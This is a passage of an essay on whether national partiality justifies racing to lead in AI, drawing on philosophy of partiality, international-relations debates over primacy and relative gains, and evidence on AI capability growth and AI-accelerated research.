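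In *Crisis Nationalism*, Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues (2021) review several philosophical defences of this special responsibility. Robert Goodin argues that people are better protected when each has a particular state, just as hospital patients get better care when each has a particular doctor. Other philosophers argue that a state can legitimately force its citizens to obey its laws only if it shows them special concern. Still others argue that citizens owe each other a fair return for keeping a shared economy going. Beaton and colleagues reply that two people can't escape what they owe to everyone else by making a special arrangement between themselves.

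An agent's powers are limited in a similar way. A lawyer may not do for a client what the client has no right to do. If Americans may not put Peruvians in serious danger to make themselves richer, they can't authorise their government to do it for them.

Goodin's comparison also works only if everyone has a state that can protect them, and he thinks other states must help people whose own state can't. Most governments have little influence over how American and Chinese companies build frontier models, so the leading states can't assume that someone else is effectively protecting the rest of the world from the risks. The argument from office also doesn't cover the companies, whose executives hold no public office.

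### The same reason for every country

If Americans may favour an American lead because it is theirs, Chinese people may favour a Chinese lead for the same reason. Many defenders of national partiality accept this. In *Nationalism*, Miller describes an egalitarian patriotism, in which people loyal to their own country recognise that others should be loyal to theirs. McMahan mentions the view that only one's own nation may be partial, and dismisses it as not worth discussing.

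People in rival countries can coherently each want their own country to lead, just as two chess players can each have a good reason to want to win. But those reasons don't help a nurse in Nairobi decide which country to support, because Americans and Chinese people have equally good reasons to want their own country to lead. If she supports whichever country would treat Kenyans better, she is relying on the effects she expects its lead to have.

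An American official who relies on national partiality must also accept that Beijing does nothing wrong merely by wanting to lead the world in AI by 2030. To object, the official would need a reason based on how China would get or use the lead. Amodei gave one when he wrote that a Chinese lead would endanger the world as well as the United States. The nurse could share that reason, whether or not Amodei is right.

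### Welfare and rank

A person can care about people's welfare without caring how they rank against others. Goodin's doctor should want her patients to recover. It would be odd if she also wanted them to be healthier than the patients on the next ward, and alarming if she delayed those patients' medicines to keep her own ahead.

McMahan notices a similar difference in the history of families. Clans and aristocratic families once competed for power and boasted of their descent from ancient heroes. Families in Western societies mostly no longer do this, but their members are still intensely loyal to each other. He hopes nations will change in the same way.

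Brighouse and Swift's approach gives another reason to separate welfare from rank. They ask which kinds of partiality a valuable relationship requires. People who never put each other first could hardly be friends. But Norwegians and Canadians have compatriots even though their countries don't lead the world in AI, so whatever is valuable about having compatriots doesn't seem to depend on such a lead.

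An American might answer that being first in technology is part of what America is. Miller argues that national identity lets people see their lives as part of a project handed down through the generations. Brighouse and Swift accept that, if he is right, a nation's particular project could affect what its members may do for each other. British people, for instance, might cite their commitment to the National Health Service. But people can also take part in a national project by arguing that their country should rethink it, as an American would by saying that the country should care less about being first.

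Sometimes people's welfare does depend on their rank. A parent whose child is applying for the last place at a good school has good reason to care how the other applicants do. A country would be in a similar position if falling behind in AI left it open to attack. Its reason to lead would then be its citizens' safety, and it would have to show that leading makes them safer.

### When every country favours its own

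Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that partiality can be self-defeating. In one of his cases, two parents can't communicate, and each can either give their own child a benefit or enable the other parent to give a bigger benefit to the other child. If both put their own child first, both children get the smaller benefit. Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating when everyone does worse, by the theory's own standard, because they all successfully follow it.

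The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose Americans and Chinese people each have a welfare of 10 if both countries develop it carefully. A country that hurries gets new medicines and economic growth sooner, which raises its own citizens' welfare by 8. But hurrying increases the risk of an accident that would harm both countries, and this added risk lowers welfare in each by 6. Hurrying therefore raises welfare by 2 in the country that hurries and lowers it by 6 in the other.

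| | China is careful | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **The US is careful** | US 10, China 10 | US 4, China 12 |
| **The US hurries** | US 12, China 4 | US 6, China 6 |

A government that cares only about its own citizens will hurry whatever the other does, because they get 12 instead of 10 if the other government doesn't hurry, and 6 instead of 4 if it does. If both governments reason this way, each country gets 6, when it would have got 10 if both governments had cared about everyone equally.

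Milder partiality would avoid this. If a government counts its own citizens' welfare *w* times as much as foreigners', it values the gain from hurrying at 2*w* and the loss at 6, so it will hurry only if *w* is more than 3. Two governments that each gave their own citizens double weight would both be careful, and both countries would get 10.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the accident risk took 9 from each country, hurrying would leave a country's own citizens worse off, and even a completely selfish government would be careful. If the risk took only 1 from each, both countries would end up with 16 by hurrying, and selfishness would do no harm. With a benefit of 8, selfish governments make both countries worse off only if that loss is between 4 and 8. So whether national partiality is self-defeating in AI depends largely on how much of the danger crosses borders.

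Partiality also gives both governments a reason to seek an agreement that reliably holds them both to being careful, since each prefers 10 to 6 for its own citizens' sake. Governments that cared only about rank would have no such reason, because no agreement can raise the rank of both.

### Lessons from vaccine nationalism

National partiality is probably most appealing when citizens' lives depend on it. In December 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries had 14% of the world's population but had secured 53% of the most promising vaccines, according to campaigners cited by Beaton and colleagues. In 2007 Miller had imagined a flu pandemic in which a government had too little vaccine for everyone. He thought it could vaccinate all its own vulnerable citizens before sending any vaccine abroad, even if some foreigners were in greater danger.

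Beaton and colleagues accept that a government may sometimes put its own citizens first in a crisis, and that it has some latitude in deciding how far to go. But they say it must first think seriously about what it owes to people in other countries, and must do something to make up for what they lose, such as suspending patents so that other countries can make a vaccine, or giving them economic help. They rule out partiality that violates foreigners' human rights or makes deprived people worse off, and they object to partiality that relies on an unfair advantage. On these grounds they condemn the hoarding of vaccines and the US government's purchase of a large part of the world's supply of remdesivir, an antiviral drug.

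The condition about unfair advantage is the most contentious. Beaton and colleagues doubt that Canada would be entitled to use its vaccine as it likes if it could buy enough to vaccinate every citizen five times over because the world economy unjustly favours it. Applied strictly, the condition could leave few rich countries free to favour their citizens at all. It is also hard to say how much of the American lead in AI comes from injustice and how much from investment, talent and luck.

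The other limits carry over to AI more easily, though not in quite the same way. A dose of vaccine that goes to an American can't also go to a Peruvian, but people everywhere can use the same trained model if there is enough compute. Chips, however, are scarce, as vaccines were, and export controls raise a question that Beaton and colleagues ask about medicines, which is whether a country is merely failing to help others or is blocking their access. Refusing to sell one's own chips looks more like failing to help, while stopping other countries from selling theirs looks more like blocking access.

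But AI, unlike a vaccine, can be used to guide a drone. When a government withholds chips that a rival could use against its citizens, it is trying to prevent harm to those citizens, and McMahan allows some partiality for that purpose. This defence covers only dangerous uses, so it wouldn't justify denying a poor country AI for diagnosing tuberculosis in order to stay further ahead.

The rule against harming outsiders is more demanding for AI than for vaccines. A country that hoards vaccine leaves foreigners exposed to a virus that is already spreading, whereas one that releases a dangerous model creates a new threat to people abroad, who had no vote on the release and may get little of the benefit. McMahan allows the least partiality in such cases, and Miller allows none. A government might still defend a very small risk, or one that is clearly worth taking for the people exposed to it,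 but it can't defend a serious risk by pointing only to what its own citizens gain.

Self-interest also limits how far a country should favour itself. Beaton and colleagues note that extreme vaccine nationalism can backfire, because a country can't protect its own people while a pandemic continues elsewhere unless it seals itself off. A country with safe AI could likewise suffer from an accident or a cyberattack that began abroad. In April 2026, Anthropic had a model that could find software vulnerabilities and had to decide who would get it first, much as governments decided who would get the first vaccines. An American official could reasonably want American hospitals to be among the first. But once someone has written a fix for software that hospitals everywhere use, giving it to hospitals in Peru takes almost nothing away from American hospitals and may stop an attack from spreading back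 to them.

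## What a leading position is good for

Scholars of foreign policy debated the uses of being first long before AI. In *International Primacy* (1993), written soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether the United States still needed to seek primacy. He measured primacy crudely, by national output, the size of the armed forces, and freedom from economic, political and geographic weaknesses. Great powers had always struggled for position, but Jervis doubted that primacy was still worth the effort. According to Walt's summary in *American Primacy* (2002), Jervis thought that nuclear weapons now limited how far great powers could threaten each other, and that norms, institutions and a spirit of compromise governed their relations.

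Huntington (1993), in *Why International Primacy Matters*, replied that the answer to Jervis's question seemed so obvious that one wondered why someone so intelligent had raised it. He conceded that people might have forgotten why primacy matters, and argued that without American primacy the world would have more violence and disorder, and less democracy and economic growth. Both men treated primacy as a means to other ends, but disagreed about how much benefit it still brought.

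Walt later listed four benefits of primacy: security, tranquillity, prosperity and influence. When he wrote, the United States produced about a quarter of the world's goods and services and spent more on defence than the next nine countries combined. A lead of four to nine months in AI is a much smaller advantage. It might bring some of these benefits, though others might depend on the rest of American strength.

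### Safety from attack

Walt argues that the strongest state is more likely than a weaker one to escape serious harm, because it has more to spend on whatever goes wrong and because few governments want it as an enemy. His examples include the American forces that deterred Soviet expansion and those that liberated Kuwait in 1991.

An AI lead would provide some of this. A country with the first model that can find software flaws has a chance to fix those in its own power grid and hospitals before anyone attacks them with a similar model. But deterrence requires a rival to see the strength and expect it to last. Aircraft carriers meet both conditions because they are easy to count and take years to build, whereas a rival can't easily tell what an unreleased model can do and may have one like it within a year. Jervis's doubt also applies to AI, unless the lead is large enough to end the rivalry,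 because China has nuclear weapons and a better American model doesn't remove them.

Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, think a lead would deter China. They compare the AI contest to the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, which had no finish line and allowed either side to recover from falling behind. In such a race, what matters is where each side stands at any given moment. If China drew level but didn't expect to stay level, they argue, its leader Xi Jinping might decide that this was his last chance to attack Taiwan.

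The paper's historical examples also suggest that a steadily widening American lead could be dangerous, because it could make Beijing fear that its position will get worse. On the account the paper quotes, some of China's Nationalist leaders preferred to fight Japan in 1937 because Japan was getting stronger every year. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because they expected to become more dependent on it. The argument therefore supports a stable gap at least as well as a growing one.

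Walt's second benefit, tranquillity, also depends on the size of the gap. Two nearly equal powers can each persuade themselves that they would win a war, but when one is far ahead, Walt writes, it doesn't need to fight and the others don't dare. He adds that some two hundred thousand American troops in Europe and Asia kept countries there from worrying so much about each other. The current AI lead is narrow enough for both sides to believe that they could win, and higher benchmark scores don't reassure other countries the way troops stationed there do.

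It isn't clear that a wide gap in power keeps the peace. Powell (1996) ties the risk of war to the mismatch between each state's share of power and its share of the benefits under the existing arrangements. Suppose two states divide something worth 100, and that in a war each would expect to win a share equal to its share of power but lose 10 from the fighting. A state with 70% of the power that holds only 50 would expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it has a reason to fight. If it already held 70, fighting would leave it worse off. Two equally powerful states that hold 50 each also have no reason to fight, because each would expect only 40 from a war.

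By this reasoning, the danger from AI lies mostly in sudden shifts of power. If AI quickly made either the United States or China much stronger, that country could demand more than before, and the other might refuse.

Keeping ahead can also be expensive. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that arm to deter each other. The more a state must spend on deterrence, the less it values the status quo and the more tempting an attack becomes. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it. This can happen even if neither state misreads the other's intentions.

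### One leader or several

The most direct benefit of an AI lead is probably influence. Walt argues that a state that can manage without others gets better terms when it cooperates with them. The country with the best models and chips can decide who gets them and on what conditions. Bessent makes this kind of argument when he claims that China talks about AI only because the United States is ahead.

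That influence lasts only while other countries lack a good substitute, and for many purposes they can already download a Chinese open-weight model. Walt also points out that weaker states often care more about an issue than the leader does. Serbia, for example, resisted American pressure for nearly a decade. China might endure heavy economic pressure over Taiwan, however good American models are.

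Much of Walt's case doesn't depend on which country leads. A wide gap should discourage challengers whoever is ahead, and a single leader can settle rules that several equals would argue about for years. With AI, a clear leader might be able to require everyone who wants its chips to test their models for dangerous abilities. A formal model by Randall Stone and his co-authors gives this some support, but in the model a large leading state builds institutions with a narrow group of partners who each contribute a lot, while a smaller leader gathers a broader group who each contribute little. A dominant AI power might therefore produce strict rules that few countries helped write.

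An American who accepts the general case should prefer China being far ahead in AI to China and America being nearly level. Most wouldn't, presumably because they expect China to use a lead less well than America would.

The main objection is that other states combine against a leader. They can't be sure that it will use its power well, so they look for ways to restrain it. Even Walt gives this as the reason France, Russia and China cooperated against American policy towards Iraq and Serbia. He considered such efforts modest, partly because the United States is far from the other major powers. Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* argues that people who see no resistance are looking only for military alliances. States can also practise what Layne calls leash-slipping, building up enough strength to act independently of the leader. Beijing's pressure on Chinese companies to buy Chinese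 chips looks like an example, though Beijing might want a chip industry even if no other country were ahead.

Not everyone thinks that resistance matters much. In the debate *US decline or primacy*, Wohlforth and Brooks maintain that the United States faces fairly weak constraints on its use of power, while Layne holds that pursuing primacy has hastened its decline. In *Neo-Primacy and the Pitfalls of US Strategy toward China*, Shifrinson (2020) observes that primacy failed on its own terms, because it was meant to prevent a rival of similar strength from emerging and China emerged. He thinks trying to regain dominance is riskier than trying to keep it was, because the United States would then be upsetting the existing order. That could make conflict with China more likely and deprive the United States of other states' help.

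Shifrinson was writing about power in general, but export controls fit his description. They hold a rival back, and they work only if Dutch and Taiwanese firms comply. If those firms' governments came to see the United States as the main source of trouble, the controls would be hard to maintain.

A leading country can also become careless of other people's interests. Walt warns that very strong states are tempted by extremely ambitious goals, and that their leaders come to assume they can do almost anything. A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objects to casting the United States as the world's umpire because umpires don't play in the game. The same objection applies to a country that wants to write the world's rules for AI while its own companies sell most of the AI.

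Walt's remedy is for the leader to give others some say. He suggests that the United States should rarely use force on a large scale unless at least one other major power joins in. An AI leader could do something similar by letting other governments test its most dangerous models before release. The leader would lose some freedom of action, which Walt considers one of the benefits of primacy, but other countries would have less reason to work against it.

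Walt also thought that letting others catch up would waste most of the American lead's advantages, but that extending the lead might not be worth the effort. So even on his view, the value of a lead doesn't keep growing in proportion to its size.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Many officials would object that a rival's gains are different. If China gains more from AI than the United States does, they think the United States has lost something even if it has gained too. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that this concern often leads states to turn down agreements that would benefit them but benefit their partners more.

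Grieco expressed this in a formula, which in simplified notation is

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains, W is what its rival gains, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. U is how good the result is for the state, taking that gap into account.

Suppose the United States and China could share research on preventing AI accidents, and the United States would gain 10 and China 14. Let k be the weight a country gives to the gap between its gain and the other's. If k is 0.5, the agreement is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 to the United States, which accepts. If k is 3, it is worth 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, and the United States refuses, as it would for any k above 2.5, even though the agreement would make its own citizens safer. China would accept at any value of k, because the gap is in its favour.

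China could save the agreement by giving up some of its gain. If it transferred 2 to the United States, each would have 12, the gap would disappear, and k would no longer matter. States sometimes make such payments. Grieco notes that Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank in the late 1960s, which helped attract Norway to a proposed economic union.

Lieshout (1992) points out in *Neo-institutional realism* that a state should compare an agreement with what will happen if it refuses, a comparison Grieco left out. A state facing destruction will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. In the AI example, an agreement worth −2 to the United States is still the better choice if refusing it would lead to an accident worth −20. The more dangerous AI is without cooperation, the weaker a rival's larger share becomes as a reason to refuse.

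The formula also leaves open where k comes from. States may simply like being ahead, in which case they would value a lead for itself. Grieco rejected this reading of realism, the school of thought he was defending, which emphasises insecurity and conflict between states. He accepted that some states may seek the highest rank, but held that all states compare themselves with others because they fear that others will get ahead. He quoted the realist Kenneth Waltz's explanation that a state which gains twice as much as another may use the difference to damage or destroy the other.

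If that is the reason, k should fall when a state can't use its extra gains in this way. Powell made this argument in 1991 with a model in which states' concern for relative gains depends on the constraints they face. A state has to worry about a rival's larger gain when fighting does little enough harm to the attacker to be worthwhile, because the rival could use that gain to attack later. Otherwise, the gap is harmless and the state can take whatever agreement benefits it most. Powell added in *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994) that Grieco's formula might be shorthand for a longer calculation like this, though he doubted that Grieco saw it that way.

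Duncan Snidal replied that when two states in a world of many make an agreement, each may fall behind its partner but pull ahead of everyone else. Suppose the United States worried about India as much as about China, and India gained nothing from the agreement. China's gain of 14 and India's of 0 would average 7, less than the United States' 10, so the United States would now come out ahead. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell had ignored other reasons for caring about gaps. Snidal offered a further proof that his result didn't depend on those assumptions. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003), Mosher still thought the result rested on two inaccurate assumptions.

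Snidal's argument offers little reassurance about AI at the moment, whether or not his assumptions are right, because only two countries are close to the frontier. Powell's argument is more useful. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Steven Miller (2024) draws the lesson that how much a state cares about relative gains needs explaining, and that scholars who assume it have mistaken an effect for a cause.

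A government that cares about its rank in AI for this reason is worried about an attack, or about threats it couldn't resist, so its worry should vary with the kind of AI. An American official has good reason to put a high k on models that can break into military networks and a low one on models that read X-rays, even if China is the rival in both cases. A single k for all AI would make the United States turn down cooperation on medicine because of a danger that comes from other kinds of AI.

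### Getting richer without being first

Prosperity is the benefit politicians mention most often. In Walt's account, it comes indirectly: American power keeps the peace, peace makes investors and governments less afraid of depending on foreigners, and trade grows. Drezner (2013), in *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that policymakers had exaggerated the economic benefits of military dominance. The best evidence was for benefits that the whole world shares, such as an open trading system, and military strength played only a supporting part in those. An AI lead seems even less likely to bring prosperity this way, particularly if the leading country restricts trade in chips to protect its lead.

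The more common argument is that countries compete economically much as companies do, so the one with the best AI will take business from the rest. The economist Paul Krugman attacked this view in 1994, when many Americans feared that Japan was overtaking them. He argued that Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals because neither buys much from the other, whereas countries are each other's customers and suppliers. When Japan became more productive, it sold Americans better and cheaper goods and had more money to spend on American ones.

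Krugman used American figures to test whether foreign competition had slowed growth in the country's purchasing power. Output per hour grew by 1.85% a year from 1959 to 1973 and by only 0.73% a year from 1973 to 1990. Growth in what that output could buy, which also depends on import and export prices, slowed from 1.87% to 0.65%. Nearly all of this slowdown came from weaker productivity growth at home, so foreign competition could explain very little of it.

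Krugman's argument, applied to AI, suggests that most of the economic benefit will come from using AI. If an AI system halves the time a builder in Ohio spends on paperwork, she gains just as much from a Chinese model as from an American one. She may gain more if Chinese competition has made AI cheaper. The same is true of a hospital that uses AI to read scans, and of patients who take a drug that AI helped to discover, as long as they can get it.

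Some benefits do require a lead. The company with the best model can charge more for it, and its home country gets much of the resulting profit, tax and highly paid work. A country that trails may also get each advance later. If AI added two percentage points a year to growth and a country got every improvement six months late, its output would be about 1% lower than if it got them on time. That is a lot of money, but the loss doesn't compound unless the delay grows. A country that can buy the leader's models on the day of release also avoids most of the loss.

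Dependence is a better reason for concern, because a foreign supplier can cut off access. Vance had this in mind when he warned about relying on Chinese AI. But a country doesn't have to be first to protect itself. It can use several suppliers, keep copies of open-weight models that nobody can take back, and build an adequate model of its own.

Krugman acknowledged that faster growth abroad could reduce a country's status and power even if it didn't affect living standards. Prasad and Welch worry about power. They argue that if China developed economically transformative AI first, the gap in output between China and the United States could grow exponentially, and that economic size decided the Second World War. Suppose two economies start at 100, and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 5%. After twenty years they will be at about 149 and 265. People in the slower country will be about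 50% richer, which is what Krugman cares about, but their economy will have gone from equalling their rival's to being 56% of its size. As in Powell's argument about relative gains, whether that should alarm them depends on whether the rival could use its size against them.

Even for national power, though, being the first to build a technology may matter less than using it widely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, takes this view based on his study of how industrial revolutions changed the ranking of great powers. He distinguishes between leading a new industry and spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the foremost economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine-based manufacturing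 in the United States, which relied on large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Similarly, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy.

Prasad and Welch's own example fits Ding's view. They trace America's wartime output of tanks and aircraft to its large civilian industry, especially its car factories. Those factories mattered because there were so many of them, and the United States could build them without having invented the car.

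AI may not follow the same pattern. Electricity took decades to change how factories worked, and followers in Ding's cases had a long time to catch up in using new technology. If AI systems can do much of the work of installing themselves in a business, the country with the best models might also adopt them fastest, as Anthropic expects. But many obstacles to adoption have little to do with how capable the model is. A hospital may have its records on paper, or a regulator may not have decided who is liable when the software is wrong. A country that deals with these problems can benefit from each new model, including those built abroad.

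## Whether the first country to advanced AI would gain lasting dominance

In the industrial revolutions Ding studies, countries that were behind had decades to catch up. Some people think the first country to build superintelligence would quickly become strong enough to dominate its rivals permanently, before they could catch up. If so, being a few months ahead at the right moment could matter more than anything else a country does with AI.

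The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave this kind of dominance its usual name, a "decisive strategic advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to nations in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons and wrote that in the race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

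The idea spread quickly in American politics. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that by the end of 2024, Amodei had called on democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and the commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

The argument needs four premises:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI would make its first holder strong enough to dominate every other country, including nuclear powers.
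2. The advantage would last, because rivals couldn't copy the AI or build their own in time.
3. The country that built the AI would stay in control of it.
4. Rivals couldn't stop the project before it succeeded.

If each of the four premises has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is only 24%.

### How far ahead is far enough

The value of a months-long lead depends on how much AI improves in that time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

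The slower rate is close to a doubling every four months. At that pace, a lead of *m* months makes the leader's AI 2^(*m*/4) times as capable by this measure:

- An eight-month lead gives a factor of 2^2 = 4.
- An 18-month lead gives a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23.

With a doubling every 89 days, the factors would be nearly 7 and about 70.

A factor of 4 means that if Chinese models could succeed at half of five-hour tasks, American models could succeed at half of 20-hour tasks. That would be very useful to a software company, but it wouldn't make an army four times as strong. Steps of the same multiple also differ in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

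Tests may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If tests overstated the horizons of American and Chinese models by the same factor, the ratio between those horizons would stay the same. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, and when growth is slower, a lead of the same number of months is a smaller advantage.

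Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would let a country defeat a rival just short of it. People who expect dominance tend to assume such a threshold. A country with very advanced AI might well defeat one that had only today's models, but perhaps not one whose AI was slightly worse. In the illustration Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give, a country might need AI at level 30 to defeat competitors at level 15.

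A rival's nuclear weapons are the hardest test of any such advantage. As Katzke and Futerman point out, the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose a major city to do so. Suppose a country has 200 warheads that can reach its enemy, and the enemy's AI-designed weapons and defences have a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of stopping all 200. Even if the chance of stopping each warhead were 99.9%, there would be an 18% chance that at least one got through.

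The chances might not be independent. A single flaw in a command network could disable many missiles at once, and AI is getting good at finding such flaws. But Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems aren't networked, so a cyberattack couldn't easily disrupt them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could also make missiles and submarines much easier to locate. The attacker would still have to destroy them almost simultaneously, with weapons it had already built.

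Weapons designed by AI would take time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Suppose an American model designs a far better drone, and the United States needs two years to build enough of them to win a war. If a Chinese model produces an equally good design eight months later and China builds at the same speed, China will have its drones eight months after the United States does. Those eight months would be dangerous for China, but it could have up to two years' warning. China also has more industrial robots and might build faster.

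So an eight-month lead at anything like the current pace would almost certainly not overcome a nuclear deterrent. An 18-month lead might, but only if the leader's AI made an extraordinary military discovery and the leader could use it before its rivals caught up. A factor of 23 on software tasks isn't much evidence that either would happen.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Arbel and Tokson think AI advances spread too easily for a lead to last. Companies sometimes give their advances away. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Competitors also copy without permission. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own models on the responses, a technique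 called distillation.

Sometimes competitors only need to know that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and revealed little about how it had built the model. But competitors could see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

A government could also steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels. Only the highest would protect a company against a well-resourced state that made the theft a top priority. In 2025 they put the leading AI companies at level two or three, and thought it very unlikely that quick fixes could get them to level four or five within a few months. Katzke and Futerman think that stricter security, such as isolated computers and intense surveillance, could deter talented researchers from joining a project. They also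 point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last, citing stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. Leaders in both fields have stayed ahead for decades because followers need huge investment, specialised factories and skills that nobody has fully written down. Arbel and Tokson contrast this with AI, where knowledge spreads through papers, public access to models and researchers who change employers.

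The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because advanced AI runs on chips made with that lithography. Anthropic argues that without it Chinese companies can't make enough good chips to challenge the United States and its allies, and that China can't yet mass-produce the fast memory AI chips need. China could steal a model quickly and still be unable to run as many copies as the United States. If China had a seventh of America's compute, as Wang estimates, it could run one million AI researchers when America could run seven million, even if the models were identical.

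Anthropic has given different accounts of how important compute is. In May 2026 it wrote that most gains in capability had historically come from using more compute, and called better algorithms "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders typically overestimated the figure.

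If Kaplan is right about recent years, ideas make up more of the American lead than the May paper implied, and they are easier to lose than data centres because researchers can take them to competitors. Still, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The reason given in the May paper is that labs with more compute can run more experiments and so discover more improvements. A lead of that kind can survive constant leaks as long as the leader finds new ideas faster than the old ones spread, but because the leader has to keep renewing it, it falls well short of permanent dominance.

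### When AI does the research

Everything so far assumes that AI improves at a steady pace. The best argument for lasting dominance is that AI will increasingly do AI research, so whoever has the best AI will also improve it fastest.

There is now some evidence of this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what METR's staff found during eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, when they interviewed employees and studied internal data. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times.

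Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable precaution if ideas leak as easily as Arbel and Tokson think, but the public has to take AI's role in the speed-up largely on trust.

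If AI has doubled the pace of capability growth, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through both training compute and better algorithms. If each normally contributes 1 unit of growth, the total is 2. If the total doubles to 4 and compute still contributes 1, algorithms must contribute 3, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

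Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, the work has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra guesses a factor of about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally report a factor of about twelve.

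It isn't clear that the process will keep accelerating. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware, industrial capacity and electricity as the eventual limits. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings count against the strongest version of this view, because research has already sped up a lot without compute growing any faster. But he still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will slow progress later. He thinks whether the acceleration continues "could go either way", and expects AI progress to become two to three times faster even if it doesn't.

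Faster progress makes a short lead more valuable because the same number of months produces a larger gap in capability. Suppose China goes through every stage of AI progress, including any speed-up, eight months after the United States. If capability doubles every four months, the American advantage is a factor of 2^2 = 4. Once both countries have sped up to a doubling every two months, the same eight-month lead gives a factor of 2^4 = 16. With a doubling every month, it gives a factor of 2^8 = 256.

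For the same reason, slow leaks of ideas to competitors become less reassuring. If they need four months to copy an idea, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, a leader whose AI doubles in capability every month will be 16 times ahead by the time they have copied it.

This is the one scenario in which a lead like today's could plausibly become decisive, and nobody can rule it out. But the acceleration would be mostly in software. Factories, missile tests and submarine hunts would probably speed up much less, at least at first. A country could therefore have a 256-fold advantage in AI research and still need years to turn it into weapons. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI found a way to win without those weapons, such as a cyberattack that disabled a rival's government and armed forces together.

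### What being first has brought so far

Even a temporary lead in AI can be very valuable. Anthropic's partners have been using the model Mythos Preview to find software vulnerabilities since April 2026, and with its help the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who said that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had set up an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

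A lead in finding software bugs tends to shrink as a country uses it. When Firefox's makers fix a bug, they fix it for Chinese users too. A government that kept a bug secret to use in an attack would probably reveal it by attacking, and others might find it before then. CAISI's cyber tests of GLM-5.2 also showed that Chinese models are only months behind at this work.

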